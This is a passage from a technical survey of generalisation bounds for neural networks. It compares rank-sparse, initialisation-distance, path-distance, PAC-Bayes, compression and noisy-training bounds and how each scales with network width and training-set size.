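In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei measure how close a weight matrix is to low rank with Schatten quasi-norms, which sum the p-th powers of the matrix's singular values for some p between 0 and 2. Dividing each singular value by the largest before summing gives a soft version of the rank. A matrix with two singular values of 10 and ninety-eight of 0.1 has rank 100, but its soft rank at p = 1 is 2.98. At p = 0 the soft rank equals the ordinary rank.

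The proof splits each matrix at a threshold. The few large singular values form a low-rank matrix, whose parameters it counts. The many small ones form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, to which a norm-based argument applies. Ignoring logarithms, a hidden layer U of a two-layer network then contributes

(r‖U‖σ‖V‖σ/γ)^(2p/(p+2)) × (soft rank)^(2/(p+2)) × (h + d)^(1 + p/(p+2))

to the capacity. The bound holds for every p at once, so one can choose the best value after training.

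The formula still contains the width, with an exponent that rises from 1 at p = 0 to 1.5 at p = 2. In the best case, where the rank stays the same as the network gets wider, the capacity of a layer between two hidden layers of width h grows in proportion to h, whereas its number of weights grows in proportion to h². Doubling the width then increases the bound by 41%, compared with 100% for a bound that scales with the square root of the number of weights.

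The bound also works well only when the reference matrix is zero, because a difference from random weights would usually not have low rank, so the starting weights become a problem again. At h = 32,768 and d = 3,072, the smallest singular value of a random U0 is about half the largest, so a wide two-layer network that stays near its starting point has almost full soft rank. The bound would probably help little for the networks in the 2018 comparison, which were trained without weight decay.

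Ledent and colleagues encouraged low rank in their experiments. On MNIST, they placed four linear layers before each of three nonlinear hidden layers and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network per width, with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, and held every spectral norm at 1. Their bounds grew more slowly with width than the competing ones. The level stretch between 300 and 700 units on CIFAR-10 appeared when they fixed p at a moderate value for all layers. When they chose p to minimise the bound, it was often 0 for the convolutional layers, and at p = 0 the bound amounts to counting parameters.

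The comparison leaves out all constants and logarithms, so it shows only relative growth. Ledent and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one also optimises the bound aggressively.

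## Bounds measured from the starting weights

The Frobenius distance from initialisation does not grow with width the way the (2,1) distance does. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured it in networks with four hidden layers. They trained on MNIST until at least 99% of the examples had a margin of 10 or more, and ran further experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. The distance stayed level or fell as the networks got wider, apart from a slight logarithmic rise in some very wide ones. The norm of the weights, which is their distance from the origin, grows in proportion to √h.

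An untrained network shows why the origin is a poor reference point. Its weights do not depend on the training set, so its generalisation gap is about 1/√n at every width. But under the initialisation that Nagarajan and Kolter use, the product of the squared Frobenius norms of its L layers grows in proportion to h^(L−2). With four hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies this product by eight. The network's distance from its initial weights is zero at every width.

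A bound can measure distance from the starting weights U0 because they are drawn at random before training and so do not depend on the data. As the width h grows, random starting weights lie farther from the origin. A ball around the origin must therefore grow to contain the trained networks, while a ball around the starting weights may not have to.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved a width-independent bound of this kind only for networks without an activation function. In these networks, the signed sum of a layer's outputs over the training set is the weight matrix times the signed sum of its inputs. The matrix can stretch this sum by a factor of at most the spectral norm of its starting value, which does not grow with h in their setup, plus its distance from that value. Multiplying these factors over the layers gives a complexity that contains no h, though it grows like the L-th power of the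 distance. The argument fails for ReLU networks, which they left as an open case, because the ReLU acts on each example separately, before the sum.

### Why wide networks move less

A simple calculation explains most of the effect. Take a network with one output and outgoing weights of size 1/√h with random signs, and suppose training must raise the output by 1 on an input of length 1. About half the hidden units are active on that input. If each active unit moves its incoming weights by β along the input, in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by (h/2) × β/√h = β√h/2. So each active unit must move by β = 2/√h, which is 0.18 at h = 128 and 0.011 at h = 32,768. The Frobenius distance from the starting weights is √2 at both widths.

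The distance can also fall, because the output layer can do more of the work in a wide network. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the limit of infinite width, where the random hidden layer already contains every possible feature. Training only the output layer would then be enough to minimise the training error. They infer that the optimiser has less tuning to do in the hidden layer as the network gets wider. This is an intuition and not a theorem about the networks they trained, but in those networks each unit's movement did shrink faster than 1/√h. (The distance also grows with the number of training examples.)

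### One limit for each hidden unit

In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound for two-layer ReLU networks that uses these distances. They describe each hidden unit j by two numbers. The unit capacity βⱼ is the distance that training moved its incoming weight vector, and the unit impact αⱼ is the length of its outgoing weight vector. The function class contains every network whose units stay within given limits on both numbers. With a margin loss, its Rademacher complexity is at most

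(2√(2c) + 2)/(γn) × Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ‖X‖ + ‖uⱼ⁰X‖),

where ‖X‖ is the root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and ‖uⱼ⁰X‖ is the length of the list of signals that unit j receives from the n training inputs at the start.

The six-weight network has starting rows (3, 3) and (0, 4). Both units moved by 1 and their impacts are 1 and 2, so Σαⱼβⱼ = 3. The four training points from the first section give ‖X‖ = 3.74, so the movement contributes 11.2 to the sum. The starting weights contribute 27.9, more than twice as much.

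The bound of Bartlett and colleagues multiplies every unit's movement by the spectral norm of the output layer. The newer bound multiplies each unit's movement (its capacity) by the norm of only that unit's outgoing weights (its impact). If all h units have impact a/√h and capacity b/√h, the sum of these products is ab at any width, whereas the older product of norms can be as large as ab√h.

The proof handles the training examples one at a time. For a given example, the two possible random signs set two networks from the class against each other, and the difference in their losses is at most √2/γ times the distance between their outputs. That distance splits into a sum over hidden units, with two parts for each unit:

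1. The change in its outgoing weights, times the size of its incoming signal. The signal is at most βⱼ times the input length plus the size of the starting signal.
2. Its impact αⱼ, times the change in its incoming signal, which the ReLU cannot increase.

The proof can then replace the loss with functions that are linear in the weights, and the first section's calculation for linear functions applies to each unit. In the second part, the starting weights add nothing because the correlation between a fixed function and random signs is zero on average.

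The lower bound from the same paper, also used in the spectral-norm section, matches the term Σαⱼβⱼ‖X‖ up to a constant for networks with one output. Its data set consists of copies of h perpendicular inputs. For each group of identical inputs, the network adds up the random signs and responds only if the total is positive. The weights that do this use every unit's full allowance of movement and impact. If the units may not move at all, the class reduces to linear functions of the starting features, so the term with the starting weights is also unavoidable. A substantially better bound would therefore need a smaller class.

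### The cost of choosing the limits after training

Nobody knows the α's and β's before training, so the proof again has to cover a list of possible limits, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the list's length. For a bound with one or two norms, the list is short. Here there are 2h limits, one α and one β for every unit.

Neyshabur and colleagues construct a list in which every possible set of unit norms fits under an entry only slightly larger overall. The logarithm of the list's length is at most 5h for each layer. The final bound contains the product ‖V‖F × ‖U − U0‖F, the term with the starting weights, and an extra term of about 3√(5h/n). For CIFAR-10, the extra term is 0.34 at h = 128, 0.96 at h = 1,024 and 5.4 at h = 32,768.

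In their experiments, this term was small compared with the rest of the bound, and they suspect that it is an artefact of the proof. But it exceeds 1 on its own above about 1,100 units, so the bound would still not be useful for wide networks.

A second theorem shrinks the extra term but makes the main term larger. In the main term, it replaces the Frobenius norm of the unit norms with their p-norm, multiplied by h^(1/2 − 1/p). The bound is unchanged at p = 2, and for larger p the extra term shrinks to about √(h e^(−p)/n). With p = ln h, the extra term depends on width only through logarithms.

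The value of the new expression depends on how evenly the units moved. With h = 32,768 and a Frobenius distance of 10, it is also 10 if all units moved equally. If only one unit moved, it is about 666. Trained hidden layers are dense, so the first case is closer to reality, but the constant in front of the main term is also about seven times as large as before. Because the norms are fairly even in such networks, Neyshabur and colleagues expect this version to keep falling at larger widths. Both versions cover only two-layer networks.

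### Description lengths and smooth activation functions

Two other lines of work remove the √h term by different methods. Daniely and Granot developed one in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (2019). They use the fact that a short approximate description length limits the size of a class. This length is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a random approximation of any function in the class. The approximation must be right on average and have limited variance.

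They later applied this to two-layer networks with one output. According to Lei and Xie, the resulting bound is proportional to

(r/√n) × ‖V‖F × (‖U0‖σ + ‖U − U0‖F),

where r is the largest input length. It applies to any activation function of limited slope. It still depends on h and d through logarithms, and Lei and Xie leave it out of their numerical comparison because its logarithms and constants are hard to track.

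Magen and Shamir removed the logarithms too, in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*. Their bound contains neither h nor d, but it requires a smooth activation function, whose slope changes at a rate of at most μ. The ReLU is not smooth, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The smooth function ln(1 + e^(kx))/k stays within 0.7/k of the ReLU and has μ = k/4. Approximating the ReLU to within 0.007 this way needs k = 100 and therefore μ = 25, and the required number of examples grows with the square of μ. Magen and Shamir do not know whether smoothness is necessary.

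They also proved that a small distance from initialisation is not enough on its own for a width-independent guarantee. They considered activations that can be any function of all the hidden signals together, as long as it does not magnify differences, instead of acting on each unit separately. If U0 is zero, a width-independent guarantee exists, although the number of examples it needs is exponential in the squared norm. No such guarantee exists for nonzero U0, even if U0 is tiny and training moves U by a Frobenius distance of only 1.

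In the counterexample, the starting weights turn the i-th input into a code for the number i. The change in the weights adds a code for the complete list of labels, which is the same for every input. The activation function then looks up the i-th label in the list. This lets a network with 2n hidden units fit any labels on n points. Bounds that start from U0 therefore have to rely on real activation functions treating each unit separately, as the unit-by-unit proof does.

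A similar construction works with a convex loss, where stochastic gradient descent provably learns from a number of examples that does not depend on the width. Uniform convergence fails there because the ball around U0 contains bad functions, even though stochastic gradient descent avoids them.

### The path norm of the movement

Lei and Xie combined the distance from initialisation with the path norm in April 2026. For each hidden unit, they multiply the sum of its absolute outgoing weights by the distance the unit moved, then add the products over all units. We can call this measure the path distance κ. For a network with one output, it equals Σαⱼβⱼ.

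Lei and Xie define their class of networks by limiting only three numbers for the whole network, ‖U − U0‖F, ‖V‖F and κ, whereas the 2018 result limits each unit separately. Their list of possible limits is therefore short, and covering all of them adds only a logarithm of these norms to the bound instead of a term proportional to √h.

The proof cannot split each unit into a length and a direction, as the peeling proof for Frobenius norms does, because the change in a unit's output does not double when its distance from a nonzero starting point doubles. Lei and Xie replace the split with these steps:

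1. **Separate the starting features.** Write each unit's output as its starting output plus the change. The starting outputs are fixed features, so this part of the network is linear in V. Its complexity is at most ‖V‖F times the size of the table of starting outputs, divided by n (for one output).
2. **Divide by the distance moved.** For every unit, divide the change in output by the distance its weights moved. The ratio is at most the input length, since the activation has limited slope. The rest of the network's match with random signs is then at most κ times the best match of any single unit's ratio.
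3. **Set aside the units that barely moved.** Dividing by a tiny distance would cause trouble, so the proof bounds units below a small threshold separately, using ‖V‖F.
4. **Sort the others into shells.** One shell contains distances between the threshold and twice the threshold, the next goes up to four times the threshold, and so on. Within a shell, distances differ by at most a factor of 2, so treating them as equal costs at most that factor. Every shell then has the same complexity, however large its distances are.
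5. **Take the best over all units and shells.** Choosing the best among N classes adds a term proportional to √(ln N), and N is about 2hc times the number of shells.

Theorists also call step 4 peeling, although it removes shells of distance, not layers of the network. The width enters through step 5. The factor containing ln N grows from roughly 8 at h = 64 to roughly 12 at h = 262,144.

For networks with one output and ReLU units, Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound for classes that limit ‖U − U0‖F and ‖V‖F. It matches the Frobenius version of their result up to a logarithmic factor. One part of the lower bound comes from networks that put all the allowed change in U into the hidden unit with the smallest starting weights. The other part comes from networks whose hidden units stay at their starting values, so the term from step 1 is unavoidable for this class.

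The table compares the bounds for one output, without constants, logarithms of n or the common factor of input size over √n.

| Bound | Terms | Explicit width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ‖V‖F × (‖U0‖σ + ‖U − U0‖F) | √h, added | ReLU |
| Daniely and Granot | ‖V‖F × (‖U0‖σ + ‖U − U0‖F) | logarithm | limited slope |
| Magen and Shamir | ‖V‖F × (‖U0‖σ + ‖U − U0‖F × (1 + r‖U0‖σ)) | none | smooth |
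| Lei and Xie | ‖V‖F × typical size of the starting outputs + κ | logarithm under a root | limited slope |

The path distance is never larger than √c × ‖V‖F × ‖U − U0‖F, and it is smaller by a factor of √h if all outgoing weights equal 1/√h and only one unit moves. In practice the gain is probably modest, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so units with larger outgoing weights tend to move farther. When the distance each unit moves is exactly proportional to its outgoing weight, κ equals the Frobenius product. Dropping the √h term may therefore matter more than changing the norm.

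### A bound below 1

Lei and Xie evaluated their bound on telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10, repeating every run with five random seeds. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights, or about 20,000 for each training image.

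With all constants included, the bound hardly changed with width and stayed below 1 in every setting. None of the other bounds calculated did so, including the VC bound, the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the 2018 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. The new bound is a large improvement on those in the 2018 comparison, which were all vacuous.

However, a value below 1 is a weak test on these tasks. A classifier that always answers "1" on the MNIST task is wrong on 48% of the training images, so a guarantee of 0.7 would not show that a trained network does better than that classifier. The bound also limits only the gap between the test error and the training margin loss, so a guarantee for the test error has to include the training margin loss.

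That training loss need not be small. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 256, these limits are about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Stopping early tightens the bound because it keeps the weights close to their starting values. The networks in the 2018 comparison had to learn ten classes and reach a cross-entropy of 0.01, which moves the weights further.

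The constants show how little movement the bound allows. For one output and inputs of length 1, the part that contains the path distance is

2(κ + 1)(4.24 + Cs)/√n,

where C is the factor that grows from about 8 to about 12. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the inputs point in a common direction. For the widest MNIST network, the expression comes to between 0.07 and 0.28 times (κ + 1), depending on s. It stays below 1 only if κ is below about 12 in the best case and 2.6 in the worst. Harder tasks or longer training could easily exceed this, and Lei and Xie did not test any. They also leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

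### The variance of the starting weights

The term from step 1 depends on how large the hidden outputs are before training, which depends on the initialisation rule, so the flat curve may depend on that rule too. Lei and Xie drew the initial weights of both layers from a "Kaiming Gaussian" distribution, a name that covers two rules. One sets the variance of each entry to 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs, and the other to 2 divided by its number of outputs. For U0, these variances are 2/d and 2/h.

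For an input of length 1, each of the h starting signals has this variance, and the ReLU halves the sum of their squares on average. The squared length of the vector of hidden outputs is therefore about h/d under the first rule and 1 under the second. The term in the bound is the length of this vector times 2(‖V‖F + 1)/√n.

The table below gives its value for the MNIST task, where Lei and Xie enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 1,024. It assumes that the norm of V stays near its starting value of √2, which follows from a starting variance of 2/h. The table also gives the main term of the older bound based on the standard path norm, evaluated at the starting weights.

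| Width h | Starting-output term, U0 variance 2/d | Standard path-norm term, 2/d | Starting-output term, 2/h | Standard path-norm term, 2/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 32,768 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 262,144 | 0.68 | 29 | 0.04 | 1.8 |

With a variance of 2/d, the new bound would grow with width, because its starting-output term grows in proportion to √h. At the largest width, that term alone would bring the bound most of the way to 1. With a variance of 2/h, the term is constant, but so are the standard path norm, at about 51, and the product of the Frobenius norms, at 64. The older bounds would be too large, but at the start of training they would not grow with width, so the new bound would have no growth to remove.

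Lei and Xie write that the term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialisation and that their measurements support this. That is true if the entries of U0 have variance 2/h. PyTorch, the library they used, divides by the number of inputs by default, which gives 2/d. Dividing by the number of outputs in both layers would not keep the term from increasing, because the entries of V0 would then have variance 2 and the term would reach about 13 at the largest width. Lei and Xie do not state which variance they used, so it is unclear which column describes their experiment.

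The same question arises for the other bounds in this section because they contain the spectral norm of U0. With d = 1,024, this norm rises from 1.8 at h = 64 to 24 at h = 262,144 under the 2/d rule, and falls from 7.1 to 1.5 under the 2/h rule. The 2018 bound fell with width up to 32,768 units because the movement shrank, but under the 2/d rule the spectral norm would eventually make it rise again.

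A small change to step 1 might remove the growth. The starting output weights V0 are also fixed before training, so the network built from U0 and V0 is a single function and adds nothing to the complexity. The term then depends on ‖V − V0‖F instead of ‖V‖F. This helps if V moves little, and when a wide hidden layer has large outputs, small changes in V are enough to change a score. In the networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained, however, the norm of V was nearly equal to the distance of V from initialisation, and Lei and Xie cite this as their reason for measuring V from zero.

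## PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for noisy training

The distance that training moves the weights is hard to interpret without knowing how precisely the weights need to be set. A distance of 10 is small if the network still classifies well after random changes of that size, and large if tiny changes ruin it. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, measure distance relative to the amount of random noise that the weights can tolerate. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

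### A bound on a randomised network

The theorem applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution Q for every prediction. Q, called the posterior, can depend on the training data in any way. Theorists compare it with a prior P, another distribution over weights, which they must fix before seeing the data.

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much likelier those weights are under Q than under P. For example, if P covers 1,024 settings equally and Q covers 8 of them equally, each of the 8 is 128 times as likely under Q, and the divergence is ln 128 ≈ 4.85. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every Q satisfies

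average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))),

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q.

Valle-Pérez and Louis compare choosing a prior to betting on which functions training will produce. If the posterior Q puts all its probability on one function, and the prior P gives that function probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p). This equals ln N for a uniform prior over N functions, as in the counting argument behind the VC bound, and is smaller if the prior gives the function a probability above 1/N.

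For networks, P is often a normal distribution centred on the starting weights, and Q is one centred on the trained weights. If both have standard deviation s for every weight and the centres are a distance D apart, the divergence is D²/(2s²). The number of weights does not appear in this formula. With D = 10, s = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the divergence is 5,000 and the second term of the bound is 0.22. Doubling s halves that term but may increase the average training error. Width can therefore affect this bound only through D and the amount of noise the network tolerates.

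### Why the noise has to shrink

One of the bounds in the 2018 comparison contains an explicit factor of √h. The factor comes from a proof in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017), which uses the theorem to bound the test error of an ordinary network without noise. For two layers, the proof works as follows.

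1. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Margins then change by less than γ/2. One can replace the noisy network with the original one by counting every training point with a margin of γ or less as an error. The second term becomes 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).
2. Let A and B be the noise added to U and V. If their spectral norms are at most half those of U and V, the scores change by at most e·r(‖V‖σ‖A‖σ + ‖U‖σ‖B‖σ), where r is the largest input length and e ≈ 2.72.
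3. Let A be an h × h matrix whose entries are normal with standard deviation s. It turns a fixed vector of length 1 into h numbers of typical size s, which form a vector of length about s√h. The largest stretch over all vectors is about 2s√h. The proof uses the limit s√(2h ln(4Lh)), which holds for all layers at once with probability at least 1/2.
4. To keep the scores within γ/4, s must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√h, apart from the logarithm. The divergence contains 1/s², so it grows in proportion to h, and the bound grows in proportion to √h.

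If the norms and the margin stay the same, widening the network from 128 to 32,768 units reduces the permitted noise by a factor of 16 and multiplies the divergence by 256. The bound grows by a factor of 16, plus a little for the logarithm. (U has d columns, so its noise matrix has a spectral norm of about s(√h + √d). On CIFAR-10 this grows only 3.5-fold over the same range, but the theorem uses the largest layer size for every matrix.)

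Step 2 bounds the effect of the noise in its worst direction. On an input of length 1, the noise in U adds a vector of length s√h to the hidden signals, but each score depends only on that vector's component along the output's weights. Because the noise points in a random direction, this component typically has size s. With h = 10,000, s = 0.001 and output weights of length 1, a score changes by about 0.001, but the proof allows for a change of 0.1. (This assumes that the noise is too small to switch many units on or off.) The proof cannot use the typical change on one input because Step 1 requires the same noise to be harmless on every possible input.

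The covering-number proof of Bartlett and colleagues gets the same factor from its (2,1) norm. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the two bounds match when all hidden units have incoming weights of the same length. Otherwise the (2,1) version is better. They also find that, in the best case for the margin, their bound is lower than the VC bound only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. They don't expect this of unstructured random matrices, which are the kind of weight matrices a wide network has when it is close to its random start.

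The noise scaling is still in use. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built a texture classifier whose starting weights carry out a known signal-processing algorithm, and then trained it while restricting its movement. For networks within a distance R of the start, the second term of their bound is

4√((R² h ln(4Lh)/τ² + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

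where h is the largest dimension of any weight matrix and τ is the size of weight change that the scores tolerate. Setting the noise limit from step 3 equal to τ gives exactly this divergence. If R and τ stay fixed, doubling h raises the term by at least 41%. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues use the bound as a reason to keep R small, and say that its numerical value is not the purpose of their analysis. In their experiments on four image collections, networks that moved less from the algorithmic start tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

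### Measuring the noise a network tolerates

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, measured the effect of the noise instead of bounding it with spectral norms. They obtained what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 MNIST images.

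1. They trained each network with SGD for 20 passes, to almost zero training error.
2. They centred P on the random starting weights, with one variance for all weights, and Q on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
3. They then ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. These steps adjusted the centre of Q, all its variances and the variance of P.
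4. Finally, they rounded the variance of P to a value from a list fixed in advance, which keeps the theorem valid, and estimated the training error of the randomised network from 150,000 random draws of the weights.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error with noise | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
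| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |

The bounds come from a sharper form of the theorem, which helps when the training error is small. For the first network, the average training error is 0.028 and the divergence divided by n is about 0.094, so the sharper form gives a bound of 0.161, compared with 0.245 from the square-root form. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these bounds are nonvacuous. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

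The bound still rises with width. With two hidden layers, going from 300 to 1,200 units per layer raises it by 31%, although the test error stays at 0.015. The number of weights grows 7.3-fold over the same range, so a bound proportional to the square root of that number would grow 2.7-fold. Dziugaite and Roy consider the increase small for networks that differ so much in size.

The slow growth makes sense because Q can give a weight that hardly affects the output nearly the same distribution as P does, so that weight adds almost nothing to the divergence. Widening the single hidden layer from 600 to 1,200 units added 472,000 weights but only 833 to the divergence, or about 0.002 per weight. The spectral-norm proof uses the same noise level for every weight, so its bound cannot benefit from this.

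Some of the remaining growth may come from counting the same function many times. Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and h units have h! orderings. If the prior treats all orderings alike, as one centred at zero does, spreading the posterior over all of them can lower the divergence by at most ln h!, which is about 3,200 for 600 units and 7,300 for 1,200. Dziugaite and Roy could not calculate the reduction, but they suspected that the true bounds for large networks are much lower. They centred the prior on the starting weights partly because random initialisation singles out one ordering, and this gave much better bounds than a prior centred at zero.

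These bounds apply to the randomised network, whose test error is about twice that of the network SGD produced. The SGD solution stayed well inside the region that Q covers, so the results describe networks near the trained one. For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a path-norm bound on a 600-unit network, and it became vacuous during the first pass through the data, even after they had reduced the starting weights 400-fold.

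### Compressed networks

Compressing the trained network can also make the divergence small. If a code describes the compressed network in k bits, a prior that gives each k-bit description the probability 2^(−k) makes the divergence k ln 2. With a 10,000-bit description and 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.26. A wide network would have the same term as a narrow one if it compressed to the same number of bits.

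Valle-Pérez and Louis reviewed the early results of this kind. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks trained on large datasets, but the bounds were loose, and by 2020 nobody had studied how well they followed the true error. Also in 2018, Arora and colleagues compressed networks whose layers dampen noise. Their bound fell with the test error during training but was still vacuous. It also depends on measured properties, and it is hard to predict how these change with architecture.

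How these bounds change with width depends on how the compressed size changes. Casper and colleagues found that the number of indispensable units grew more slowly than the width, so compression may slow a bound's growth without stopping it. Compression bounds also apply only to the compressed network, not to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a PAC-Bayes bound for the original network in 2018, but according to Valle-Pérez and Louis it is vacuous and has the wrong trend with both width and depth.

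### Probabilities of functions instead of weights

A divergence between distributions over weights also includes differences that leave the function unchanged, such as the order of the hidden units. Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid this by defining P and Q over functions. They prove that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights.

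Their prior is the distribution of functions that a network computes with random weights. The posterior is the same distribution restricted to functions that label every training example correctly. The divergence between them is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. Statisticians call p the marginal likelihood. For problems with two classes, the theorem is

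test error < 1 − exp(−(ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′))/(n − 1)),

with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and 1 − δ′ over functions drawn from the posterior. If n = 10,000 and p = e^(−2000), the limit is about 0.18. Unlike the basic theorem, this one applies to a single drawn function instead of an average.

Drawing from this posterior is the same as guess and check, the method that Alexander and colleagues compared with gradient descent. The theorem therefore applies exactly to guess and check, but it applies to SGD only if SGD finds functions with probabilities similar to those under guess and check. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which it approximately does. In matrix factorisation, however, guess and check and gradient descent gave increasingly different results as width grew.

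The probability p is far too small to estimate by sampling. Valle-Pérez and Louis use the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint normal distribution. They calculate or estimate its covariances and then approximate the probability that all n outputs have the correct sign. The amount of computation grows like n³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

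Tests of the bound covered 19 architectures, from plain fully connected networks to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and five image datasets with the classes merged into two. The bound followed the test error across datasets and training-set sizes, and it increased with the share of wrong labels on the datasets where this was tested. It also ranked architectures fairly well. All its values were below 1, but the formula guarantees that, so its closeness to the test error is better evidence for the bound.

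The calculation assumes infinite width, so it gives the same value for a network with 128 units per layer as for one with 32,768, and the bound cannot capture the effect of width. The theorem does not require infinite width, and Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest calculating p with corrections for finite width.

The neural tangent kernel describes very wide networks in the lazy regime. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, bounds based on it depend very little on width once the network is wide enough, and the main term of one of them is below 1. These bounds have a similar limitation, however, because their assumptions often require networks much wider, or learning rates much smaller, than those used in practice.

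### Noise during training

Noise can also be part of the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds normally distributed noise to every weight after each SGD step. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) uses this noise to bound how much information the final weights can contain about the training data. If they contain little, the generalisation gap cannot be large.

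Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient for a batch of examples. The information that one step can pass on is at most the variance of that movement divided by twice the variance of the noise. Let b be the batch size, η the learning rate and 2η/β the variance of the noise. Adding up the steps gives, for an error rate,

expected gap ≤ (√(2b)/4n) × Σ over batches √(Σ over uses of the batch: βη × gradient variance).

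The gradient variance measures how much the gradient differs between runs with different data and noise, summed over all weights. Wang and colleagues estimated it from four runs. Earlier bounds for SGLD often used the largest gradient that any weights and any data point could produce, which depends only on the architecture.

The formula does not contain the width h. A wider network has more weights to sum over, but its gradients become small once it fits the training set. Wider networks usually fit the training set sooner, which may be why the bound falls with width.

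Wang and colleagues trained networks of five widths on 5,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, until the networks classified every training image correctly. The MNIST networks were fully connected with 16 to 256 units per layer, and the others were convolutional with 8 to 128 filters. On all three datasets, the measured generalisation gap and the bound fell as the networks got wider. In a separate test with 27 networks, the rank correlation between the bound and the gap when only the width varied was 1.00 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. For an earlier SGLD bound, the correlation on MNIST was 0.26.

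However, Wang and colleagues scaled the bound in their plots across widths, multiplying it by 0.0007 for MNIST and SVHN and by 0.0009 for CIFAR-10. A height of 0.05 on the plot means a bound of about 71 on MNIST and 56 on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that their bounds may be vacuous. Because they chose the factor for each dataset, the plots are evidence for the trend with width but not for the size of the gap.

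The bound is this large partly because the training noise is small. Its standard deviation was 0.002 times the learning rate, or 0.00006 at the start of training. With the reported settings, the bound is about 11 times the square root of the gradient variance summed over all uses of a batch. With 400 passes through the data, the bound is below 1 only if the variance averages less than about 0.00002 per use.

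If the gradients stay the same, halving the noise doubles the bound, and removing the noise makes it infinite. Ordinary SGD adds no such noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks trained with it. One can still measure the gradient variance of these networks and test whether it falls with width.

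## Tests on training-set size and on many networks at once

Some of the bounds in the last few sections stay level or fall as networks get wider. To explain generalisation, a bound also has to change in the right direction when something other than the width changes. The most basic test is to add training data, which lowers the test error and should lower the bound.

### More data, larger bounds

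Nagarajan and Kolter ran this test in their 2019 paper on uniform convergence. They trained five-layer ReLU networks of width h = 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes n, using SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopping when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the distance from initialisation, which hardly changes with width, grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues and its PAC-Bayes version both depend on the distance and the product. The bounds also divide by √n, but the two quantities combined grew faster than √n, so the bounds grew as n^0.68.

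The table shows how the bounds change at the measured rates when the training set is ten times larger. Where the paper reports a rate for the test error, the same increase reduces that error to between 0.36 and 0.45 of its previous value.

| Network | Growth of the bounds | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, h = 128 | n^0.94 | 8.7 times as large |
| Five layers, h = 1,024 | n^0.68 | 4.8 times as large |
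| Five layers, h = 2,000 | n^0.79 | 6.2 times as large |
| Batch size 32 instead of 1 | n^(−0.23) | 0.59 times as large |
| One hidden layer, h = 50,000 | n^(−0.066) | 0.86 times as large |

The last row includes the 2018 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, the only one in their comparison that kept falling as width grew. The plot leaves out the bound's extra √(h/n) term, which falls at the right rate as n grows but is still above 1 at this width.

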